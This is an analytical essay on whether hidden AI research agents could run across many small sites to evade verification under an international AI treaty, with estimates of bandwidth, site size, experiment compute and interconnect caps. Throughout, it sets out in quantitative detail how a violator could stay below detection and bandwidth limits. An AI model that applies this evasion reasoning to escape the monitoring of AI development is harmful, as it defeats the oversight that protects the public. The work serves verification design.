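# Running AI research agents across many small sites, and what it means for detecting treaty violations

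## Why might a hidden AI research effort be split across many small sites?

Under an agreement restricting automated AI research, states would promise not to use AI systems to develop more capable ones, or to do so only within fixed limits and under inspection. Most proposed treaties on advanced AI focus on chips, because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Inspectors can therefore, in principle, count the chips, visit them and check what they are being used for.

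*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a full draft of such a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Some well-known models of 2025 already exceeded that limit. The coalition would also monitor runs down to 10²² and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task.

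The reason for banning research as well is that a violator could undermine the limit on training just by finding better methods, without ever training a large model. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. After four years, the reduction would be a factor of 81, so a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today.

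The draft relies mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to check compliance with its ban on research. Scher and colleagues think this is workable partly because so few people can do the research, probably thousands or tens of thousands. That reasoning weakens as AI takes over the work, which it has begun to do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft to take effect before AI can substantially automate AI development. After that, they argue, governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training, and the controls would be more invasive.

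AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a slowdown with inspections, partly to prevent an "intelligence explosion", a runaway loop of AI improving AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, refers to its own plan for an international effort in *How to pace the US frontier* and suggests that domestic rules might come first.

As of early December 2026, no agreement restricting automated AI research is in force, and the reported diplomacy stops well short of one. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for the technology to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump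 rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump spoke the next day of "joint guardrails", but jacquesthibs found little further detail in China's own record of the meeting (*Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). The most concrete item is a military one described by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said both sides agree that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

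### Agents, training and inference

A research agent is an AI model that works on its own for hours or days on research tasks. The model gets a task, such as finding out whether a change makes training more efficient, and writes code to test it. A computer runs the code and returns the output as text. The model reads the output, decides what to try next and repeats the process, perhaps hundreds of times, before writing up a result. This takes computing both to run the model and to run its experiments, and the experiments can easily use more.

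Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that make it up, so that it becomes more capable. In each round, the chips divide the training examples among themselves, compute how the weights should change, and combine their results before the next round, which starts from the new weights. With hundreds of billions of weights, these updates are large, and the rounds follow one another quickly, so developers keep the chips for a training run close together or connect them with very fast links. Low-communication training methods let sites work alone for many steps and exchange compressed updates only occasionally, which reduces the need for proximity or fast links but does not eliminate it.

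Inference means running a finished model to produce output. This doesn't change the model's weights, so sites have no updates to combine. A model copy, which is one complete set of weights loaded on a group of chips, can answer requests without help from other sites. Each site must be large enough to hold a copy, and the largest models need a group of chips connected by fast links. Those links run within a single site, though, and inference may need very little inter-site traffic, which is the data that must pass between locations.

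A site's size is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip from the US company Nvidia. An H100 and its supporting equipment draw about one kilowatt, so *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts.

Treaty designers have to distinguish the declaration threshold from the detection threshold. The declaration threshold is the size above which an agreement requires a group of chips to be registered and monitored, which is 16 H100-equivalents in the MIRI draft. The detection threshold is the size of the smallest undeclared site that inspectors and intelligence services can count on finding, which is roughly 10 megawatts for satellites alone. Negotiators can lower the declaration threshold by changing the treaty text, but that doesn't help inspectors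 find smaller sites.

A hidden site can be below or above the declaration threshold, and a violator could use either kind. A site below the threshold is illegal only if it is part of a forbidden joint effort. A site above it is illegal from the first day but may be too small for anyone to notice.

### The argument in five steps

The case for splitting up a hidden research effort goes like this.

1. Research agents run as inference. An agent can write code, start experiments and read results without any change to its own weights. The obvious doubt concerns the experiments, since many experiments in AI research are themselves training runs. Whether a violator can disperse the experiments as well as the agents decides how much of the work this step covers.
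2. Copies of a model work independently. A thousand copies can take on a thousand tasks at the same time. Research is partly a collective business, though, and copies that never hear from one another will repeat each other's work and miss each other's discoveries. The test is what it costs to coordinate them across many sites.
3. So the sites need no fast links. To check this, one has to add up the data that must pass between sites running research agents. One also has to ask how results would come together to train a better model. Among the things to collect are rollouts, which are recorded attempts by a model at a task, scored and then used to train it further.
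4. So a violator can cut the effort into sites too small to declare or find. This assumes that many small sites are harder to find than one large one, which is not obvious, because every additional site is another chance of discovery. There is also the question of whether a violator would build hidden sites at all if the agents could run on rented or declared machines.
5. So a limit on the size of a site does not limit the total. If that is right, the remaining question is what a declaration threshold can still do, and whether an agreement should rely more on chip accounting, which means tracking every AI chip from factory to owner and location so that missing chips show up as a gap in the total.

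Ten thousand H100-equivalents in one building draw about 10 megawatts. Spread evenly over a hundred sites, they draw about 100 kilowatts at each. If the first three steps of the argument hold, they can still do nearly the same amount of research.

Parts of the argument could be right while others fail. Sites might exchange almost no data and still be detected through purchases, staff or electricity bills. Or every site might stay hidden while the effort achieves little, because its experiments needed a large cluster. Dispersal helps a violator evade rules about sites, but none of the five steps makes chips easier to get, and the violator still has to obtain the same number from an industry with very few producers.

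### Where the argument comes from

Most writing on verifying AI agreements is concerned with one large training run spread over many sites, rather than with dispersed research agents. As MIRI explains in a summary, if inspectors watch the large data centres, would-be cheaters will look for ways to distribute their training runs across smaller ones. The corresponding argument for research agents has to be pieced together from passing remarks.

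*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ten ways to detect violations. It notes that methods such as satellite imaging and energy monitoring work less well when computing is distributed across several smaller sites. Among topics for future work, it mentions that states might want to ban certain uses of finished models, such as AI research that could set off uncontrolled AI development. It does not connect the two points.

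In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) worry that sites of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. One of the remedies they find most promising is a cap on the data that can enter or leave a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside, which is enough for text inference but not for ordinary training. The cap looks sensible against dispersed training but does much less against research agents, because it is designed to let inference continue. Scher and Thiergart do say that international coordination may need to focus on inference in future.

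*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. One of its goals for inspectors is to confirm that nobody has hidden data centres or "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" that could be used for violations. That wording is broad enough to include research agents, although the paper's discussion of dispersal is about training. The more recent *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) also focuses on training. It considers hidden capacity split into many "islands", and its test case is a covert training run that has to finish within two years.

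Two statements by Koopmanschap and Barten bear on the fifth step. They count the search for hidden capacity as a success when no facility above the threshold remains unknown. They also observe that undetected chips can violate an agreement if their combined computing power exceeds the threshold. These statements are equivalent if all the hidden chips are at one big site, but if the chips are split across a hundred small sites, each below the threshold, inspectors could meet the test for success and still miss the violation.

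*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments might regulate inference, comes closest to stating this argument directly. Ansari writes that many small, scattered inference deployments may together rival the computing of one concentrated frontier deployment, without any one of them becoming large enough to detect. Ansari deserves credit for most of steps three to five, but the claim is a single sentence without figures, and it concerns inference in general. Ansari also has in mind networks that split one request among many machines, which is technically harder than placing a complete model copy at each site.

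Ansari's wider survey gives some reason to take the point seriously. The training thresholds in existing rules, such as the 10²⁵ operations at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, impose no duties on inference. Ansari also rates none of twenty mechanisms for monitoring or controlling inference as adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the models itself. That result is not very surprising, since nearly all of the twenty depend on the cooperation of whoever operates the platform, and a state in breach of a treaty would not cooperate.

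Scher and colleagues warn that AI able to automate AI research would call for controls on inference. Sites in a dispersed training run must keep exchanging updates to the weights, and a cap on bandwidth can slow or stop that exchange. Research agents may not have this weakness, depending on how much data they need to send, and that difference matters a good deal to an inspector.

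## How much data must pass between sites that run research agents?

The amount of data that must pass between sites depends mostly on whether each site can hold a whole copy of the model. Chips that share a copy exchange data constantly, while chips that hold different copies send each other almost nothing. An ordinary internet connection is therefore enough for the agents when each site holds a whole copy. When a copy is split across sites, the constant exchange between its chips needs far more bandwidth than an ordinary connection provides.

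### How a group of chips runs one model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces of words averaging about four characters in English. To produce a token, the chips run the text so far through the model's layers, successive stages of calculation that each have their own weights. The weights must be in the chips' fast memory, because fetching them from a disk for every token would take far too long. A single chip doesn't have enough memory for a large model, so operators spread the weights over several chips.

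One common method is to split every layer across the group. Each chip does its share of the arithmetic, and the chips combine their partial results before starting the next layer. Scher and Thiergart note that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, represents each token between layers as a list of 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes at two bytes per number. The model has 126 layers with two exchanges in each, so a chip has to exchange roughly 8 megabytes to produce one token, which takes up 4 bytes as text.

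Data centres have links fast enough for this. *DualPath* (2026) describes a standard Nvidia design in which eight chips in one machine share very fast internal links, and each chip also has its own connection to other machines at up to 400 gigabits a second.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which only a few of many sub-networks process each token. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and activates 16 of its 896 experts per token, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide by the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. This design greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may need any of the experts and the group has to hold them all.

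Groups of chips that each hold a complete copy of the model have no partial results to combine, but inside large data centres they sometimes pass each other a KV cache, and agents make this more common. The cache holds intermediate results for every token in an ongoing conversation, so that the chips don't have to process the whole text again at each step. These caches are large, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, points out that agents reuse so much earlier text that operators need to move them efficiently between machines. vLLM also supports an arrangement in which one group reads prompts and passes the cache to another, which writes the replies. In NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* deployment guide, that transfer runs over the fast network inside a rack.

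Moving caches helps a big installation get more work done, but small sites can do without it. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calculates from K3's published design that its cache takes up 22.9 gibibytes per million tokens. For a conversation of 120,000 tokens, typical of a coding agent, that comes to about 3 gigabytes, which would take about four minutes to send at 100 megabits a second. The text of the same conversation is half a megabyte. A dispersed effort could keep each agent at one site. If an agent did have to move, its site could send the text and the new site could rebuild the cache, though this would take some extra computing.

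### The smallest site that can hold a copy

A self-sufficient site needs at least enough chips to hold the model's weights in their combined memory, with room left for the conversations in progress. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, needs 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them have 1,280, which leaves 280 for the conversations. Such a site would draw about 16 kilowatts and be right at the declaration threshold in the MIRI draft.

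The largest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, no longer fit on 16 H100s. Hyperstack, a cloud provider, measured the files of one such model, K3, at 1,561 gigabytes, even though most of its weights take up only 4 bits each. vLLM reports that K3 "can barely fit" in a machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes each, and that it needs at least 16 of the earlier B200s. Hyperstack also ran K3 on 32 H100s, although the official instructions don't include that chip. Inspectors therefore can't ignore older chips, since enough of them can evidently replace newer ones.

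| Model | Memory for the weights | Chips for one copy | Combined memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, 375 billion weights at 8 bits | 375 GB | 8 H100s | 640 GB |
| Example model, 1 trillion weights at 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 16 H100s | 1,280 GB |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion weights, mostly at 4 bits | 1,561 GB | 8 B300s | 2,304 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | 32 H100s | 2,560 GB |

K3 is a useful reference point because models of its size are close to the frontier for the kind of work research agents do. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's October 2026 model as a further-trained version of K3. That model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. So a model that roughly matched the leading closed models of that month on this test fits in one machine with eight B300 chips.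 Each B300 has more than twice the computing power of an H100, so the machine counts as roughly 20 H100-equivalents.

A smaller model would reduce the minimum hardware each site needs. The 375-billion-weight model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) came first or second among the open-weight models in its comparison on most tests of coding and agentic work. At 8 bits per weight, it would fit on eight H100s with 265 gigabytes to spare. Its main weakness was expert-level scientific reasoning, and it also trailed on scientific research coding. A violator who wants to automate AI research may need those abilities, so this model may not fully replace a larger one.

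A site of the minimum size can run a model, but may not do so economically. The chips must read the active weights from memory to produce a token, but they can use one read for many conversations. The more memory is left for caches, the more conversations they can serve at once. According to vLLM, spreading each layer over a few chips gives quick replies but low total output, because it leaves little room for caches. GMI Cloud, another provider, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for production use, and Scher and Thiergart chose groups of 128 as a good size for inference.

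Research agents can tolerate slow replies, which helps a small site somewhat. In SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200*, each chip processed 6,192 tokens a second when every user received 30 tokens a second, but only 976 when every user received 200. People waiting at a screen will pay for faster replies, but an agent working unattended overnight doesn't need them, so its operator can choose slower replies and process more tokens on each chip.

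### How much the agents send

If a site's model copies write 20,000 tokens a second in total, and every token leaves the site as plain text at 4 bytes each, the site sends 80 kilobytes a second. That is about 0.64 megabits a second, or less than 1% of the capacity of a 100-megabit-per-second line.

Both assumptions are high for a small site. At SemiAnalysis' middle setting, where each user receives 50 tokens a second, a B200 processed 3,976 tokens a second, counting both tokens read and tokens written. Sixteen B200s would process about 64,000 tokens a second, and agents read far more than they write, so the site would write well under 20,000. Four bytes is 32 bits, but Scher and Thiergart use 17 bits per token, which is enough to pick one token out of a vocabulary of 128,000, and they expect that compression could bring this below one bit.

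If the agents' tools run somewhere else, what the models read also adds to the traffic, because prompts, code and tool output must travel to the site. A tenfold increase is a reasonable guess, which can be checked against data from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026). It recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The models wrote 187 million tokens and read 2.34 billion newly added ones, or 12.5 for each token written. At that ratio, the example site would need 8.6 megabits a second in both directions together.

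*Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports an average of 1.5 to 7.3 newly added tokens for each token the model writes, depending on the agent and task. This range is probably too high, because the newly added tokens include old text that had dropped out of the provider's cache and had to be processed again.

The figure becomes much larger if the tools resend the whole conversation at every step. The total input in the TraceLab sessions was 54.9 billion tokens, or 294 for each token written. At that ratio, the example site's traffic would be about 190 megabits a second. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* reports a similar ratio in other Claude Code sessions, where the median request had 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. But nearly all of this input is repeated text. In *TokTier* (2026), a reanalysis of the TraceLab data, the whole conversation was typically 119 to 155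 times as long as the text added in a single step. A site that stores its conversations needs to receive only the added text.

The amount of data depends largely on where the agents' tools are. An agent's files and test programs can sit on ordinary computers next to the AI chips, so that only tasks have to come in and results go out. Suppose a site runs a thousand agents and each sends back 100 kilobytes of code and findings a day. The total is 100 megabytes a day, or an average of about 9 kilobits a second, which an old telephone modem could carry.

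In ordinary training, by contrast, every site has to exchange its update to the weights at every step. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the size of an update is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes per value. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each therefore has a 200-gigabyte update. Sending it once over a 100-megabit line takes 16,000 seconds, or nearly four and a half hours, and the site also has to receive the combined update. Over a run of 100,000 steps, sending alone would take about 50 years. The example site, which writes 20,000 tokens a second, would need about a month to produce 200 gigabytes of text.

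These figures are for the simplest kind of training. Low-communication methods reduce the traffic enormously, but they start from a far higher level.

### Tests of interconnect limits

The bandwidth cap that Scher and Thiergart proposed in 2024 is based on the gap between training and inference traffic. They calculated this gap for Llama 3.1 405B on groups of 128 H100s. In ordinary training, each group must send 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second. For inference, they scaled up a published rate of 5,000 tokens a second on 16 chips to the larger group, which gave 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less than training.

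They then allowed for a violator who uses low-communication training to exchange a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often. This would still take about 13 megabytes a second, so they suggested a cap of 125 kilobytes (one megabit) a second, which would slow even that training about a hundredfold. Under the cap, loading the model onto the chips would take 75 days, so they also suggested opening the fast connection occasionally, for example once every 48 hours.

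Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the idea on real hardware in July 2026 (*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*), in a project that Scher supervised at MIRI. They rented two machines joined by a 100-gigabit network link, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, and recorded the traffic between the machines.

The training tests used an 8-billion-weight Llama model and a small mixture-of-experts model, with both machines working on the same run. The inference tests used a 70-billion-weight Llama model for text, one model for images and another for short videos. Training traffic averaged between 1 and 3 gigabytes a second. Text inference averaged around 10 kilobytes a second, about 100,000 times less than the lowest training figure. Among the inference tasks, image generation came closest to the proposed limit of one megabyte a second, with peaks of 700 kilobytes a second.

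The researchers also tried a low-communication run in which the machines exchanged updates only every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but it came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which their alarm easily detected.

The experiment is small, and its low figure for text inference is partly a result of the setup. The 70-billion-weight model ran entirely on one machine, so data passing between its layers never crossed the link being measured. The load was also light, with only one text request every two seconds in the comparison of text, images and video. The paper's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, is a better guide to a busy system. It assumes that each chip handles up to 10,000 tokens a second. A group of 72 chips then needs about 1.4 megabytes a second for inference, against more than 100 gigabytes a second for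 training. The ratio is again around 100,000, but the inference figure is now above the paper's proposed limit. Any such limit would have to rise with the size of the group and the speed of its chips.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the inspected party could easily falsify their monitor's readings, because the monitor runs as software on that party's machines. They also did not test agents or the mixed experimental work that takes up much of a developer's computing.

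Even the strict limit of one megabit a second would hamper the example site only if it kept its tools away from its chips and sent plain text. Any site with its tools next to its chips would be unaffected.

### What would force sites to be bigger or better connected

Larger models would need bigger sites. At K3's ratio of memory to weights, a model with 10 trillion weights needs about 5,600 gigabytes. Holding the weights alone would take 70 H100s or 20 B300s, and the conversations would need more. Developers of closed models mostly don't publish their sizes, so it is hard to say how close those models are to 10 trillion weights. But a site with 100 H100s has 8,000 gigabytes, so even a model several times larger than K3 would not rule out the hundred small sites in the earlier example. The minimum site size also doesn't rise in proportion to the number of weights. K3 has 2.8 times as many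 weights as the trillion-weight example but needs only 1.6 times the memory, because it stores most of them in fewer bits.

Long conversations also take up memory, and how much depends heavily on the model's design. Eight B300s running K3 have about 740 gigabytes left after loading the weights, enough for roughly 250 conversations of 120,000 tokens or 30 of a million tokens, before other overheads. Llama 3.1 70B, an older design, needs about 13 times as much cache per token, so the same space would hold only two conversations of a million tokens at that rate. A violator using an older design would need more chips at each site or shorter conversations, but not a faster connection between sites.

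Large datasets are slow to move but rarely urgent. Ten terabytes takes a little over nine days on a 100-megabit line, and K3's files take about 35 hours. If a site needs the data only once, it can wait or receive it on disks. A project that had to send each site terabytes of new data every day would need a much faster connection. Repeated large transfers would most likely be new versions of the weights.

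Network delay between sites hardly matters. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, a user request took 4.3 minutes on average and involved about nine calls to the model. If the tools were on another continent and this added 0.2 seconds to each call, the request would take less than two seconds longer.

The connection between sites matters most when a single copy of the model is split across them. If one site holds the first half of the layers and another holds the second half, each token must be sent between them as a list of numbers instead of a few bytes of text. At Llama's 33 kilobytes per token, a copy that writes 20,000 tokens a second would send over 5 gigabits a second, or around 70 if it also read new text at the TraceLab ratio. Splitting every layer across sites is worse, because each exchange between sites then adds a delay. For K3, which has 93 layers, two exchanges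 per layer at 10 milliseconds each would make one token take nearly two seconds, whereas vLLM's 16-chip installation writes 118 tokens a second for a single user without special acceleration.

Inspectors could use this at declared sites. Scher and Thiergart point out that an operator could show it isn't running very large models by keeping its chips in groups of four, with only slow links between the groups. Four H100s have 320 gigabytes of memory, far too little for K3. Capping the bandwidth between groups that each hold a complete copy of the model doesn't hinder research agents, but capping it between groups too small to hold a copy would stop them, provided that the models capable of the research stay large.

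## Can the experiments be dispersed as well as the agents?

A violator can disperse most kinds of experiment along with the agents, but not the largest ones. A site with 100 H100s can train small models, evaluate bigger ones and filter data without help from other sites. It can't check whether a new method still works in a training run thousands of times larger. How much this holds a violator back depends on how often research needs such checks, and researchers disagree about that.

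The traffic figures so far cover the tokens that agents read and write, but not their experiments, which probably take up more chips. Eight B300s, or about 20 H100-equivalents, have memory for roughly 250 agents' conversations with Kimi K3, so each agent uses about 0.08 H100-equivalents. If every agent also keeps one H100 busy with experiments, the experiments use about 12 times as much computing as the agents themselves. Experiments would then take up about 9,250 of the 10,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier example.

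### How AI companies divide their computing

Public estimates mostly divide a company's computing into research and development (R&D) and inference for customers, and don't list research agents separately. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. Most of these numbers come from press reports, but Epoch AI had to guess how many years OpenAI was spreading some of its research costs over.

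Final training runs, the ones that produce released models, account for only a small part of R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. R&D other than final runs made up about two-thirds of OpenAI's total compute spending that year, including inference.

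To see whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu looked at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D computing costs when they went public in January 2026. They estimated the operations behind each company's released models and converted them into dollars under a range of assumptions about chip efficiency and rental prices. For Anthropic, Epoch AI uses the reported $4.1 billion in 2025 training costs as the R&D figure and estimates $2.7 billion in inference costs from the company's reported profit margin.

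| Company and period | R&D computing | Share for final training runs | H100s this would rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 285,000 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | no estimate | 234,000 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 12,300 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 8,000 |

The last column assumes a price of $2 per H100-hour, which is within Denain and Wu's range. At that price, a hidden effort with 10,000 H100-equivalents would have about as much computing as MiniMax or Z.ai used for all their R&D, and about 4% of what Anthropic used in 2025. That is enough for a serious AI company, though not for a leading one. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, which is help that a hidden effort might lack.

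The figures measure spending, which probably overstates the experiments' share of actual operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug. The figures also describe a period before agents did much of the research, and budgets have grown since. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

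Better figures may come from the regular, audited disclosures that Dean and Larsen (2026) propose for AI companies in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would log the inference their own staff and agents use separately from other R&D, and link it to the experiments the agents launched. Auditors could then calculate how much computing an agent's experiments need per unit of inference, which would help inspectors estimate what a hidden effort of a given size could do.

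### Which experiments fit a small site

An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Denain and Wu assume that training achieves 15% to 35% of this peak. At 30%, a site with 100 H100s performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations a day. We can use this rate to estimate how long experiments would take there.

| Type of experiment | Example | Operations | Time on 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
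| Small training runs | All the models in the paper that introduced the Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 22 minutes |
| Evaluation | 1,000 agent tasks of a million tokens each, on a model with 100 billion active weights | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2 hours |
| More efficient code | The experiments behind FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 6 hours |
| Data filtering | A model with a billion weights reading a trillion tokens | 2 × 10²¹ | 19 hours |
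| Test at a hundredth of frontier scale | One training run | 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| Frontier training run | One training run | 10²⁶ | 106 years |

The Transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models, and FlashAttention is a faster way to do one of its main calculations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives the figures for both. The evaluation and filtering examples use the rule of thumb that a model performs two operations per active weight for each token. Evaluations would take longer than the table suggests, because inference uses a chip's arithmetic less efficiently than training does, but most would still finish within a day. The filtering job's trillion tokens are about 4 terabytes of text, which a 100-megabit line could deliver in under four days.

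Work on inference code is especially easy to disperse. The goal is often to get the same output from a model with less time or memory, so an agent can check a change by running the model briefly before and after. In Barnett's data, nine of 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations for similar reasons, although some needed a fair number of chips. For example, ZeRO, which divides the memory needs of training among many chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

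A test at a hundredth of frontier scale is too large for the small site. It would occupy the site for a year, whereas 10,000 H100s in one building could finish it in about four days. Frontier runs use even larger clusters. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months.

Barnett's study is the most direct evidence on how much research can fit within such limits. It covers the 36 innovations in pretraining (the first and most general stage of training) that went into two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model for the original paper, and noted the hardware. About half would have been possible on eight H100s or fewer, and about half with no more operations than were used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Barnett concludes that limits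 on computing alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

This helps a violator, but the study measures only the compute used to invent a method, not the compute needed to establish that it can be trusted. Barnett counts only the experiments reported in the papers, which leaves out failed attempts. Large-scale tests often came later, in other papers or inside companies. The study also omits research at the closed companies and work on the later stages of training.

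The requirements are also rising. Excluding innovations with negligible needs, operations per innovation grew 2.5-fold each year and hardware grew 2.1-fold. If these trends continue, by 2028 the typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations. A site with 100 H100s would then need a year to run one innovation's experiments. Barnett expects researchers short of computing power to run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier, so these trends may overstate what a violator needs.

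### Do small experiments predict what works at scale?

Those who doubt that small experiments are enough point out that some methods pay off only in large training runs. The best-known example is the Transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, drawing on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, reports that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced, grows with scale. A researcher who compared the two only in tiny models would have underestimated one of the field's most important advances.

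Dispersed agents may discard a method like this because it does little in small tests, and even if they keep it, they can't make full use of it without a large training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Agents that test it only at 10²⁰ would see a gain of 10%, which they could easily mistake for noise.

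The usual answer is to extrapolate. If the gain in Davidson's example grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in scale, it is 1.4 at 10²¹ operations and 1.8 at 10²². Agents at a site with 100 H100s could make one run at each of the three scales in less than five days, see the gain growing, and predict the fourfold gain at 10²⁵. AI companies do much the same when they test ideas on a series of small models before committing to a big one.

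But extrapolation works only while the trend holds, and it has misled developers before. Until 2022, they followed a mistaken rule, fitted to smaller runs, for dividing computing between a bigger model and more training data. A violator would also have to extrapolate further than a company. Going from 10²² operations to a frontier run of 10²⁶ is a 10,000-fold increase, while a company with a large cluster can test at a tenth or a hundredth of the final scale. Combining many new methods makes extrapolation even less reliable, since each may work alone but interfere with the others in a large model.

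Davidson thinks that even if gains from better training methods depend on scale, this would do little to hold back an intelligence explosion. His argument is mainly about measurement. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that would have needed 10²⁶ with last year's methods. That is a 3.3-fold gain, but some of it comes from the larger scale of the new run. At last year's scale of 10²⁵, the new methods might have matched what the old ones achieved with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a 2.5-fold gain. The correction is modest because the company's training runs grew only threefold over the year.

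That reasoning is sound for a company that keeps its big cluster, but not for a hundred separate sites. Davidson considers what happens when the scale of training stops growing, whereas dispersal would reduce it by a factor of a thousand or more. In Davidson's example, most of the gain from a mixture of experts would then disappear.

Perhaps a violator could avoid the problem by doing no pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. Post-training covers the later stages of training, in which a model learns from examples, feedback and its own attempts at tasks. Much of this work is inference, because the model has to produce the attempts. If they are right, a dispersed effort could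 start from an existing model and skip pretraining experiments, which suit it worst. However, their judgement isn't based on an experiment, and companies now spend heavily on post-training too, so its experiments may also be getting larger.

### Can more agents make up for fewer experiments?

There is also disagreement about how much computing a violator would need in total. Good researchers waste fewer experiments, so a violator with many capable agents might need less computing to reach the same result. IFP, a US think tank, calls the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying "research taste". It cites a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time. IFP acknowledges that the evidence on taste is less clear than the evidence on coding.

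Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D computing)^0.45.

With ten times as much labour and the same computing, progress is 3.5 times as fast. With a tenth of the computing and the same labour, progress falls to 35% of its previous speed, and it would take 6.6 times the labour to make up the loss. So labour can replace computing in this formula, but each further cut in computing takes more additional labour to offset than the last.

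A violator with a fixed number of chips can run more agents only by running fewer experiments. If labour is proportional to the computing spent on agents, the formula gives the fastest progress when 55% of the chips run agents and 45% run experiments. A split of 90% and 10% would still give two-thirds of that speed, and 99% and 1% would give a quarter. By this formula, a violator who found experiments hard to disperse could shift chips to agents, which are easy to disperse, and lose surprisingly little speed.

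The result depends heavily on the form of the equation, in which extra agents remain useful however few experiments they can run. If agents instead run out of useful thinking to do before the next results arrive, adding more only lengthens the queue for chips. The equation also has no term for the size of an experiment. It therefore predicts no loss from splitting 10,000 chips among a hundred sites, because total computing is unchanged, even though the sites could no longer run the large experiments.

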